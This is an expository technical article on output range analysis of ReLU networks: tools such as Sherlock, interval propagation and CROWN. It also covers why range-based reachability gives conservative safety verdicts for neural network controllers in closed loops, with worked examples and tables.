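# Output range analysis of neural networks, and why it gives conservative safety verdicts in closed loops

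## What does it mean to prove a system run by a neural network safe?

Output range analysis checks a neural network by computing bounds that contain every output the network can give on a chosen set of inputs. Such bounds matter in control engineering, where a neural network may set the acceleration of a car or the turn rate of an aircraft, and engineers would like a mathematical proof that the machine stays out of danger. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) mentions networks produced by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), by learning from demonstrations, and by compressing a large lookup table into a smaller network. None of these methods guarantees that the finished system behaves correctly, so the proof has to come afterwards.

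### The network

A feedforward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and then applies a nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. A network that uses this function is called a ReLU network. The last layer usually omits the nonlinear function.

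*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-neuron example, f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3. When x is below 0.5, the ReLU returns zero, so f(x) = 3. When x is above 0.5, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, so f(x) = 2x + 2. The graph is two straight pieces that meet at a corner.

Larger ReLU networks are also made up of linear pieces. When the set of neurons that are "on" (their input is positive) is fixed and the rest are "off", only multiplication by constants and addition remain, so the network reduces to one formula of the form u = Cx + d. Another on/off pattern gives another C and d. The input space therefore splits into flat-sided regions with one formula on each, and neighbouring formulas agree along their shared border. Mathematicians call such a function continuous piecewise linear. The textbook *Mathematical theory of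 deep learning* (2024) shows that, conversely, every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed exactly by a ReLU network.

The number of regions grows quickly with the size of the network. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) counted 166 regions in a small random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. Twenty neurons could in principle have over a million on/off patterns, but most of these cannot occur. With a few hundred neurons, the count on a given input set can reach 100,000 to a million. Some controllers use smooth functions such as the sigmoid instead of the ReLU and have no linear pieces, but everything below about loops and safety applies to them too.

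### The loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and describe it by an equation ẋ = f(x, u), which gives the rate at which the state x changes. The state is a list of quantities such as positions and speeds, and u is the control input, the command that the controller sends. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the network's output changes the state, and the changed state determines the network's next output.

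The loop runs in control steps. In the notation of *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019), a method for analysing such systems, κ is the network's input-output mapping and δ is the length of a step. At time iδ the network reads the state x(iδ) and computes the command u = κ(x(iδ)). The plant then evolves under that fixed u until time (i + 1)δ, when the network reads the state again.

A car-following problem shows the parts. It comes from a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The state holds the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, one behind the other. The network controls the rear car. It has five layers of 20 neurons, and its inputs are a set speed, a desired time gap, the rear car's speed, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. It outputs an acceleration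 command u, updated every 0.1 seconds. The rear car's acceleration a follows ȧ = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v², where v is its speed, so a new command takes a moment to take effect.

### What a safety claim says

A safety claim about a closed loop needs a set of allowed starting states, a set of unsafe states and a time horizon. In the car-following problem, the gap between the cars starts between 79 and 100 (in the benchmark's units), the rear car's speed v starts between 30 and 30.2, and the front car suddenly slows down. A state is unsafe if the gap is less than 10 + 1.4v, which is about 52 at the starting speed. The rear car must avoid unsafe states for the next five seconds, which is 50 control steps.

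The reachable set at time t is the set of all states the loop can be in at that time, from any allowed starting state. Safety then has a short definition. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write X_t for the reachable set at step t and A(t) for the unsafe states at that step, and require that X_t ∩ A(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to the horizon T. In words, no reachable state is ever an unsafe one. (Their full definition also asks the system to arrive at a goal, a separate requirement.)

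*Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, gives reasons to accept a proof that covers only a limited time, such as five seconds. Engineers often know that a failure will show up within a certain time if it shows up at all. The model may also contain parameters that drift, so that it stops being valid in the long run, and proofs over unlimited time are often harder. Whatever the time limit, formal verification proves the absence of failures only in a model of the system, as Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) point out. If the equation for the car's acceleration is wrong, the proof still holds for the model but may not hold for the real car.

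Simulating the loop many times does not prove it safe, because there are infinitely many starting states and the dangerous ones can be rare. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a small system with three state variables and four modes of operation, in which only 6 of 5,000 random runs ever enter one of the modes. They also report more realistic systems where nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

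### Why verifiers enclose the reachable set

The ideal verifier would compute the reachable sets exactly and check them against the unsafe set, but this is not possible for most systems of interest. The reachability question is undecidable when the plant equations are nonlinear, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The network makes exact computation harder still, because a set of states that spans several of its linear regions splits into pieces at the control step, each shaped by a different formula, and the pieces can split again at the next step. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that exact computation works for a linear plant with a ReLU controller, but takes a lot of computation when the set of starting states is large.

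Verifiers therefore compute over-approximations, sets that certainly contain the true reachable set and may be larger. Huang and colleagues set out the usual procedure. Start with an enclosure X̂₀ of the allowed starting states, and at each control step i:

1. Compute a set U_i that contains κ(x) for every state x in X̂_i.
2. Enclose all the motion of the plant during the step, for every starting state in X̂_i and every control input in U_i.
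3. Take the enclosure at the end of the step as X̂_{i+1}, and go on to the next step.

Output range analysis is one way to compute U_i. The enclosures of the motion within a step, called flowpipes, matter because a car can hit something between sensor readings as well as during one.

The procedure works by induction. If X̂_i contains every state the loop can be in at the start of step i, then U_i contains every command the network can give there, and X̂_{i+1} contains every state the loop can be in at the end of the step. If none of these enclosures overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe, because the enclosures contain every state it can reach. But each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so any excess carries forward, and the plant's dynamics may enlarge it further.

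### Sound and conservative

A method is sound if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "don't know" for every system would be sound. A sound method is conservative when the sets it computes are so large that it fails to prove some true safety claims.

Suppose a robot is moving on a flat floor and, depending on where it started, can at a certain moment be anywhere on a quarter circle of radius 10 metres, centred on the origin, from (10, 0) to (0, 10). A crate one metre square has opposite corners at (2, 2) and (3, 3). The crate is more than five metres from the curve, so the robot cannot be touching it.

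Suppose the verifier encloses the curve in an upright box. The smallest such box has corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10) and contains the crate, so the verifier cannot rule out a collision, even though the robot is safe. The arithmetic is correct, and no tighter box exists. The proof fails because a single box cannot represent the fact that the robot is far to the right whenever it is near the bottom. Two boxes, one around each half of the curve, would both miss the crate, and the same verifier could then prove the robot safe at that moment.

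### Three possible verdicts

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, returns one of three statuses: verified, falsified or unknown. Other tools use much the same scheme.

"Verified" means that the enclosures do not overlap the unsafe set at any point in the horizon. In the 2026 competition, the tools CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved the car-following claim in under four seconds.

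"Falsified" means that the tool has found a counterexample, a single actual run from an allowed starting state into the unsafe set. For a model airplane in the same competition, JuliaReach started from the highest allowed value of every state variable, and the airplane drifted sideways out of its permitted range within seven control steps. Tools have to look for counterexamples separately from computing enclosures, because a point where an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set may lie in the excess, where the real system never goes. CORA tries random simulations first. If one of them breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with rigorous set-based bounds, since an ordinary simulation is not sound either.

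A tool returns "unknown", or undecided, when the enclosure touches the unsafe set but the tool has found no counterexample. As Akinwande and colleagues state, an inconclusive result does not imply that the system is unsafe. On the competition's quadrotor, a small drone with twelve state variables, JuliaReach returned "unknown", while CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the claim for the same drone and controller. Someone who had run only JuliaReach would have had no proof, however good the simulations looked, because only "verified" covers every allowed starting state.

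### Claims about the network and claims about the loop

"The command never exceeds the actuator limit" is a claim about the network alone. It means that κ(x) stays below a certain number for every input x in some set. A verifier can check this by analyzing a single pass through the network, without a plant equation.

"The car never hits the obstacle" is a claim about the closed loop. Whether it is true depends on how the car responds to each command and on the car's state when the command arrives, over many control steps. For example, a hard left turn can be safe or dangerous depending on where the obstacle is.

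ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why the difference matters in practice. It was designed as a huge table of rules, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Once a second, one of these networks advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or indicates that no manoeuvre is necessary. The networks became a standard test case for verification, but Bak and Tran observe that most of the work concerned network-level properties. A typical property is that the network will command a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this does not establish that the turn comes early enough, or that the next advisory will not undo it.

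Bak and Tran tested the claim that the closed loop was safe, using assumptions that favored the system. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder flying in a straight line at constant speed. Starting from near mid-air collisions (under 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation), they worked backwards to check whether any allowed starting state could lead there. They usually found a counterexample in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commands a turn that brings it back. Random testing rarely revealed such cases. For encounters in which the vertical separation was also shrinking, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced 0.07 collisions on average, or about one for every 14 batches.

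They also proved a modified version of the system safe under narrower conditions, with the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This version rounds the state to a grid before running the networks. Strictly, the proof does not carry over to the original system, which does no rounding. When they kept the same networks but lowered the speed range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

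## What does output range analysis guarantee, and how is a range computed?

Output range analysis checks claims about the network alone, such as "the command never exceeds the actuator limit". *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines the task precisely and presents a tool, Sherlock, to solve it.

### The range estimation problem

The problem starts from three things: a ReLU network with one output, which computes a function F; a set P of inputs; and a tolerance δ > 0. P is a bounded polyhedron, meaning the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, such as "the speed is between 30 and 30.2". For a network with several outputs, the analysis treats each output in turn. The answer is an interval [ℓ, u] that meets two conditions:

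- It contains every output: ℓ ≤ F(x) ≤ u for every x in P.
- It is tight: the largest output on P is at least u − δ, and the smallest is at most ℓ + δ.

The first condition makes the interval sound, and the second keeps it from being uselessly wide. Range slack is the amount by which a computed range exceeds the true one, which here is at most δ at each end.

A single output takes every value in its exact range, from minimum to maximum, because F is continuous and P is in one piece. With two outputs, the two intervals form a box, which can contain pairs of values that never occur together. If both outputs equal x for x between 0 and 1, the box is a square, but the real output pairs lie on its diagonal. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) describes how to compute the exact output set as a union of polyhedra, which in this case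 would be the diagonal.

Neither an interval nor an exact output set records which input produces which output. Suppose a steering controller reads a car's offset x from the centre of its lane, where x is between −1 and 1. A controller that outputs −x steers back towards the centre, while one that outputs x steers off the road. Both have the output range [−1, 1], so computing the range to a smaller tolerance would not distinguish them.

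### How Sherlock finds the largest output

Sherlock computes the two ends of the interval separately. To find the upper end, it alternates between a fast search that may miss the maximum and a slow search that cannot:

1. Pick a point in P.
2. Local search: move from that point to points with higher outputs until there is little more to gain. Call the output reached v.
3. Global search: ask whether any point in P has an output of at least v + δ.
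4. If there is one, go back to step 2 and start from it. If there is none, return u = v + δ.

The local search uses the network's linear pieces. Sherlock computes the slope of F on the piece that contains the current point, then finds the best point of that piece within P by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. From there it can move into a neighbouring piece. Linear programs are quick to solve, but the search may stop at a local maximum.

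Suppose a network's graph has one peak of height 4 and another of height 7, and δ is 0.1. The local search starts near the lower peak and climbs to 4. The global search looks for an output of at least 4.1 and finds a point on the side of the higher peak with an output of, say, 5. The local search climbs from there to 7. The global search then looks for an output of at least 7.1 and finds none, so Sherlock returns 7.1.

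The procedure always stops. Each successful global search raises the value by at least δ, and the value can never pass the true maximum, u*. If the first point has output v₀, the number of rounds is therefore at most (u* − v₀)/δ, rounded up. The error bound is as short to prove. When the last global search fails, no output reaches v + δ, so u* ≤ u. But v is itself an output of the network, so v ≤ u*, and adding δ to both sides gives u ≤ u* + δ. Together,

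u* ≤ u ≤ u* + δ.

Sherlock also finds an input whose output is within δ of the upper bound. The method links an output to an input for only one point at each end of the range.

### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

The global search has to cover all of P at once, with every on/off pattern that can occur there. Sherlock writes the question as a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Take a neuron that receives the value z and outputs y = max(0, z). The encoding adds a variable t, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

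- y ≥ z
- y ≤ z + Mt
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ M(1 − t)

M is a constant larger than any value that can occur in the network. If t = 0, the neuron is on, because the first two constraints force y = z and the third then requires z ≥ 0. If t = 1, the neuron is off, because the last two constraints force y = 0 and the first then requires z ≤ 0. The four constraints therefore represent the ReLU exactly.

Sherlock writes these constraints for every neuron, then adds the inequalities that define P and the requirement that the output be at least v + δ. It passes the result to Gurobi, a commercial solver, which either finds a solution or proves that there is none. A single program of this kind could also maximise F directly, but Dutta and colleagues avoided this because it can take a lot of computation in practice. They used local search for most of the increase in the output value instead.

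### The comparison with Reluplex

In 2017 the main alternative was Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues that answers yes-or-no questions about ReLU networks. Dutta and colleagues trained six networks to approximate known functions of two variables, then timed both tools on inputs from −1 to 1 in each variable, with a limit of one hour per network for Reluplex.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Sherlock | Reluplex |
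|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| 1 × 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s |
| 1 × 500 | 17.8 s | timed out |
| 1 × 500 | 7.6 s | timed out |
| 1 × 1000 | 7 min 58 s | timed out |
| 6 × 250 | 9 min 48 s | timed out |

The comparison between Sherlock and Reluplex was slightly uneven. Reluplex does not compute intervals, so Dutta and colleagues had to query it repeatedly with smaller and smaller intervals. However, they stopped at a tolerance of 0.01 for Reluplex, which is looser than the 0.001 they used for Sherlock.

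They also generated random networks, 100 of each type, and gave each tool 20 minutes per network. Many of the Reluplex runs ended early with an error. The difficulty depended heavily on the number of connections. With ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons, Sherlock solved 99 of the 100 networks when 5% of the weights were nonzero, 8 when 20% were, and none when half were. Reluplex solved 32 at 5% and none at the two higher levels. A network with 1,500 neurons, like the last one in the table, can therefore be easier to solve than a random one with 250.

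### Why no method is fast on every network

These failures are consistent with theory, because deciding whether some input in P gives an output above a threshold is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that answers are easy to check by guessing whether each ReLU is on or off, much as the 0/1 encoding does, which leaves an ordinary linear program. With n neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ possible guesses.

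To show that computing the range is hard, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. It converts the formula into a deep ReLU network with only one input, between 0 and 1, and only four neurons in each layer. The input's base-4 digits encode the choice, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The network's smallest output is exactly 0 if the formula can be satisfied and at least 1/2 if it cannot.

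Allowing a tolerance δ therefore does not make range estimation easy. Suppose an algorithm computed ranges with a tolerance of 0.001. For a satisfiable formula, the lower end of the range would be at most 0, and for an unsatisfiable one, it would be at least 0.499, so the algorithm would solve 3-SAT. Multiplying the network's output by a constant extends the argument to any fixed tolerance.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez and colleagues find an easy case, networks with one neuron per layer. The output of such a network either never decreases or never increases as the input grows, so its values at the two endpoints of an interval give its range there. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that if a network repeatedly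 takes its own output as input, with no limit on the number of repetitions, even approximating the worst output is undecidable.

These results concern the worst case, and a particular trained controller may be far easier to analyze. But they explain why most tools give up the guarantee of tolerance δ and accept a somewhat wider range than necessary in return for speed.

### Interval propagation

The method that needs the least computation propagates intervals through the network one layer at a time. At each neuron, it finds the smallest weighted sum by taking the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The opposite choice gives the largest sum. Applying the ReLU to both sums gives the neuron's output interval. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and the final interval always contains the true range.

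Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 2, two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)
- F = h₁ − h₂

Interval propagation finds that h₁ is between 0 and 2 and that h₂ is between 0 and 1. The smallest possible difference is then 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2, so the computed range is [−1, 2].

The true range is only [0, 1], so the computed range has a slack of 1 at each end. When x is at most 1, h₂ is zero and F = x. When x is above 1, F = x − (x − 1) = 1. An output of 2 would require h₁ = 2, which happens only at x = 2, and h₂ = 0, which happens only when x is at most 1. The method allows this combination because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same x. *SIRA* (2025), a work on neural-network hardware, names this "dependency problem" as the reason interval bounds may be loose. In a deep network, the loose intervals of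 one layer are the inputs to the next, so the slack tends to grow with depth.

### Merging neurons into an interval neural network

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, keep the exact solver but give it a smaller network. They merge groups of neurons within a layer and replace single weights with intervals. The result is an interval neural network, which can give many outputs for one input because each weight can take any value in its interval.

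The weight intervals must account for the number of neurons merged. Suppose two neurons each output 1 and each feed the next layer with weight 1, so that the next layer receives 2. If a single merged neuron outputs 1 and keeps the weight 1, the next layer receives only 1 instead of 2. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal therefore take the smallest and largest of the original weights and multiply both by the number of neurons merged at the source. They prove that the merged network can then produce every output of the original, so a range that holds for the merged network also holds for the original. The mixed integer encoding still works, with the lower weights in the constraints that bound a neuron from below and the upper weights in those that bound it from above.

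The width of the computed range depends heavily on which neurons are merged. In the three-neuron example, merging h₁ and h₂ widens the range because their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. The merged neuron has an output between 0 and 2 and an outgoing weight anywhere between −2 and 2, so the computed range becomes [−4, 4], which is wider than the one from plain interval propagation.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tried the method on an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Gurobi never returned an answer for the full network. They then built abstractions with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 merged neurons, choosing the groups at random 30 times for each size. Larger abstractions gave tighter upper bounds, but solving time rose steeply. At the smallest size, the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending on which neurons were grouped together.

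### Linear bounds

Current verifiers mostly use a method called CROWN, which bounds each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If a neuron always receives a positive value or always a negative one, the ReLU is already a straight line and there is nothing to approximate. Otherwise the neuron's input z lies between some a < 0 and b > 0, and Li and colleagues give the bounds

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a),

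where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the corner. Starting at the output, the method substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a lower and an upper bound on F that are linear in x. Only then does it insert the limits on x.

In the three-neuron example, x is never negative, so h₁ = x. The second neuron receives z = x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (z + 1)/2 = x/2. Hence F ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0. The lower line gives F ≤ x − α(x − 1). With α = 0 this bound is x, which can be as large as 2, but with α = 1 it is 1. Choosing α = 1 therefore recovers the true range, [0, 1], because the two copies of x cancel before the method substitutes the bounds on x.

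A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient descent. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a fast version of α-CROWN. Luna still begins with interval propagation, which LeCates and Wu describe as "computationally cheap but typically loose", to find which neurons need approximating. On a graphics processor, Luna took about 13 seconds on average to bound the outputs of image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights and biases, which are far larger than any network Sherlock could handle in 2017.

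Unlike Sherlock, Luna gives no tolerance, so the user does not know how much wider its intervals are than the true ranges. On 184 ACAS Xu problems, Luna's intervals had an average width of 867.4, compared with 882.9 for auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN. Both sets of intervals contain the true ranges, so auto_LiRPA's must be at least 15 units wider than the true ranges on average, but the excess width of Luna's remains unknown. LeCates and Wu note that Luna, like other leading verifiers, computes in floating-point arithmetic, so its bounds are sound only up to rounding errors.

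A verifier can reduce the slack by splitting the input set and bounding each part separately, which is called branch and bound. If the example's input interval is cut at x = 1, the second neuron is always off in one half and always on in the other, and the bounds become exact for any α. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of such parts at once on a graphics processor. In the worst case the number of parts still grows exponentially, so the tool runs under a time limit. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), a work on AI-controlled systems, uses the tool as a checker, giving it an input box, a candidate set of outputs and a time limit. A result of "true" proves that the candidate set contains every output.

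### Random search gives estimates, not bounds

Some recent work called output range analysis gives a much weaker guarantee. *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated annealing, a form of random search. To find the minimum, the algorithm proposes a random step from the current input and reflects the new point back if it falls outside the allowed box. It always accepts a step that lowers the output. It accepts a step that raises the output with a probability that shrinks as a "temperature" parameter falls, so it can escape local minima early in the search. It records the lowest output it finds. The algorithm only needs to run the network, so it works on any architecture.

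Every value the algorithm records is an actual output of the network, so the estimated range lies within the true range. A safety proof needs an interval that contains the true range. Rojas and colleagues prove that the estimate converges in probability to the true extreme as the number of steps goes to infinity, but they derive no rate of convergence, so their result doesn't bound the error after a finite number of steps.

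Their experiments do not fill this gap. They train networks to imitate functions whose minimum is known and check that the search comes close to that minimum. But each network only approximates its function, so its own minimum could differ from the known one. In the first test, the network's mean absolute error was about 1.0. Sherlock's local search does not give a bound on its own either, and only the global search turns its result into one. Random search is still useful for finding counterexamples.

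### Where a range is exactly what is needed

A controller respects an actuator limit if none of its commands is too large, regardless of which states produce them. Dutta and colleagues mention commands that could lock a robot arm or push a car's throttle beyond its rated limits. They trained a controller with hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons for a system with three state variables. With each variable between −0.5 and 0.5, Sherlock computed a command range of [−2.68772, 3.00263].

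An actuator that accepts commands between −3.1 and 3.1 can therefore carry out every command this controller produces on that set of states. An actuator limited to commands between −3 and 3 cannot, because Sherlock's tolerance was 0.001, so the true maximum is at least 3.00163 and some state in the box produces a command above 3. If the tolerance were unknown, the range would not show whether any command exceeds 3. The range holds only for states inside the box, and whether the system stays there also depends on the plant.

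Output range analysis can also check whether a classifier is robust to changes in its input. Dutta and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network gives each digit a score and picks the digit with the highest one. They took an image of a 5 and allowed changes to a block of 5 by 10 pixels in the top left corner. Sherlock computed that the score for 5 stayed between 9.62 and 13.4 while no other score exceeded 5.71, so none of the allowed changes can make the network read a different digit.

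The proof works because the ranges are far apart. When ranges overlap, they can allow a label to have the highest score even though the network never outputs it, so Dutta and colleagues are wrong to say that a label is possible if and only if the ranges allow it to have the highest score. Suppose that one score is x + 1 and another is x, with x between 0 and 10. Their ranges, [1, 11] and [0, 10], overlap almost completely, yet the first score is always higher by 1. LeCates and Wu avoid the problem by adding a linear layer that computes the difference between the two scores, and bounding that difference instead. In this example the range of the difference is the single number 1, which proves that the first score is always higher.

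## Why can an exact output range give a loose bound on the closed loop?

An output range describes a single pass through the network, but a closed loop runs the network again at every control step. The most direct way to prove the loop safe is to recompute the range at each step and pass it to a tool that bounds the motion of the plant. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes two advantages of this approach. Well-engineered tools already exist for both the network and the plant, and if each tool is sound, it is easy to show that the combination is too. But the bounds on the closed loop can be very loose, even when every range is exact.

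### The range-based method

The network N maps each state x to a command N(x). A range-based method follows the usual step-by-step procedure for closed loops, using the network's output range on the current state set X_i as the command set U_i. It encloses the plant's motion from every state in X_i under every command in U_i, and the enclosure at the end of the step becomes X_{i+1}.

The method is sound by the same induction as before, but it loses precision because it chooses the state and the command independently. In the real loop, the state determines the command, so only the pairs (x, N(x)) with x in X_i occur. The method instead considers every pair of a state in X_i and a command in N(X_i).

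Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network outputs −0.5x. On a graph of command against state, the true pairs form a line from (−1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5). The range-based method uses the whole rectangle around this line. The rectangle includes the corner (1, 0.5), although the network never outputs 0.5 when x is 1. A more accurate range would not help, because no smaller upright rectangle contains the line. The rectangle and the true pairs coincide only if the network gives the same command at every state in the set. Dependency loss is the error caused by treating state and command as independent.

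Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, explicitly assume that at any state in a small set, the network can give any action it gives somewhere in that set. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls the resulting conservatism excessive because, outside pathological examples, a controller would not apply both extremes of its range at every state.

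*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan) describes the method as treating the controller as an adversary. This adversary sees the current state and picks the most harmful command in the range, even one the real network gives only at some distant state. A range-based proof succeeds only if the plant stays safe whichever commands the adversary picks.

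### A safe loop that the method cannot prove safe

Consider a plant with one state variable and the equation

x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t.

The state could be a cart's distance from a mark on the floor, and u_t the distance the cart moves in one control step. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons:

N(x) = −0.5 max(x, 0) + 0.5 max(−x, 0).

When x is positive, the second term is zero and N(x) = −0.5x. When x is negative, the first term is zero and N(x) = 0.5(−x) = −0.5x. The command therefore always moves the cart halfway back to the mark. The cart starts in [−1, 1], and a state is unsafe if |x| is 2 or more. The loop is safe because the cart never leaves [−1, 1].

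The network's exact range on [−1, 1] is [−0.5, 0.5], and even plain interval propagation finds it. The true set of next states is also [−0.5, 0.5]. But the range-based method allows the state 1 to be paired with the command 0.5, and the state −1 with the command −0.5, so its next set is [−1.5, 1.5]. The network's exact range on this larger set is [−0.75, 0.75], so the method's set after the second step is [−2.25, 2.25]. That set overlaps the unsafe states, so the verdict is undecided.

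| Control step | True half-width | Range-based half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

After t steps, the true half-width is 0.5^t and the range-based one is 1.5^t.

The error compounds with each step. With the cart at 1, the network would command −0.5. The adversary instead commands 0.5, which the network gives only at −1, and the cart moves to 1.5. The adversary then commands 0.75, which the network gives only at −1.5. The real cart can never be at −1.5, but the overestimate from the first step put that state in the set, so the adversary can use 0.75 to move the cart to 2.25.

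Range slack has almost no effect here. If a tool like Sherlock returned ranges 0.001 too wide at each end, the half-width after two steps would be 2.2525 instead of 2.25. The true half-width is 0.25, so slack would account for 0.0025 of the excess and dependency loss for the other 2.

No sound method that uses only the controller's ranges on intervals centred on zero can declare −0.5x safe. The controllers −0.5x and +0.5x have the same range on every such interval, as do the lane-keeping controllers −x and x, so the method would have to declare +0.5x safe too. But +0.5x is unsafe, because it drives the cart away from the mark, from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. Splitting the interval at zero would distinguish the two controllers, since −0.5x is never positive when x is positive.

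### Growth factors

The same calculation works for any plant x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t with a controller u = kx. Substituting the controller into the plant gives x_{t+1} = (a + bk)x_t, so each step multiplies the true half-width by |a + bk|. The range-based method multiplies its half-width by |a| + |bk| instead. The state contributes |a| and the command contributes |bk|, and the two add because the method allows any command in the range at any state, including one that pushes in the same direction as the plant.

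The range-based factor is never smaller than the true one. They are equal when a and bk have the same sign or either is zero. When the signs differ, the range-based factor is larger by twice the smaller of |a| and |bk|. The last column below uses the same starting interval and unsafe set as before.

| a | bk | True factor | Range-based factor | Step at which the range-based set touches the unsafe set |
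|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 8 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | never |

The range-based bound is loose when feedback counteracts the plant, which is usually what a controller is for. As the feedback gets stronger over the first three rows, the true set shrinks faster while the range-based set grows faster. The controller in the third row brings the cart to the mark in one step, but the range-based method fails on it immediately. The plant in the fourth row is unstable, so its state would drift away without a controller. The controller stabilises it, but the range-based set nearly doubles at every step.

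If |a| is at least 1, the range-based bound never shrinks, for any network. The width of the next interval is |a| times the width of the current one, plus |b| times the width of the output range, and the second term cannot be negative. A range-based method that keeps the states in one undivided interval therefore cannot prove that such a plant settles.

Running the controller more often does not tighten the bound either, because each step adds less error but there are more steps. For example, suppose the plant is ẋ = u and the controller u = −x reads the state every δ seconds. Each step multiplies the true half-width of the state interval by 1 − δ, and the half-width computed from the output range by 1 + δ. Over one second, these factors compound to 0.35 and 2.59 with δ = 0.1, and to 0.37 and 2.70 with δ = 0.01. As δ shrinks further, they approach 1/e and e.

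### When ranges are enough

A range-based proof can cover any length of time if |a| + |bk| is less than 1. This means the plant must contract strongly enough by itself that even the worst commands cannot undo the contraction. With a = 0.5 and bk = −0.3, each step multiplies the range-based half-width by 0.8. The true factor is 0.2, so the bound is loose, but it still proves that the state never leaves its starting interval.

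Even if the bound grows, the proof can still succeed when the horizon is short or the starting set is small. With a growth factor of 1.5 and unsafe states from 2 upwards, a starting half-width of 1 allows a proof over one step, 0.1 allows seven steps, and 0.01 allows thirteen. Shrinking the starting set tenfold adds only about six steps because the bound still grows by half at each step. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern across tools, in which range methods often do well on simple case studies but can accumulate large errors when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large.

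Ranges also lose no information where the network's output is constant. Julian and Kochenderfer used a range-based method on the mountain car problem, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Their network chooses whether to accelerate left, accelerate right, or do neither. They divided the states into 341,523 small cells and proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state. A verification tool found 344,127 possible actions across the cells, so more than 99% of the cells had only one possible action and left the adversary no choice.

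A successful range-based proof holds for any controller whose command lies in U_i whenever the state lies in X_i. For the plant with a = 0.5, the proof for the controller with bk = −0.3 also covers the one with bk = 0.3, and one that picks a random command from the range at each step. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the analysis of the plant if its new ranges on the same sets stay within the old ones. But the proof does not use how the network adjusts its command to the state within each X_i.

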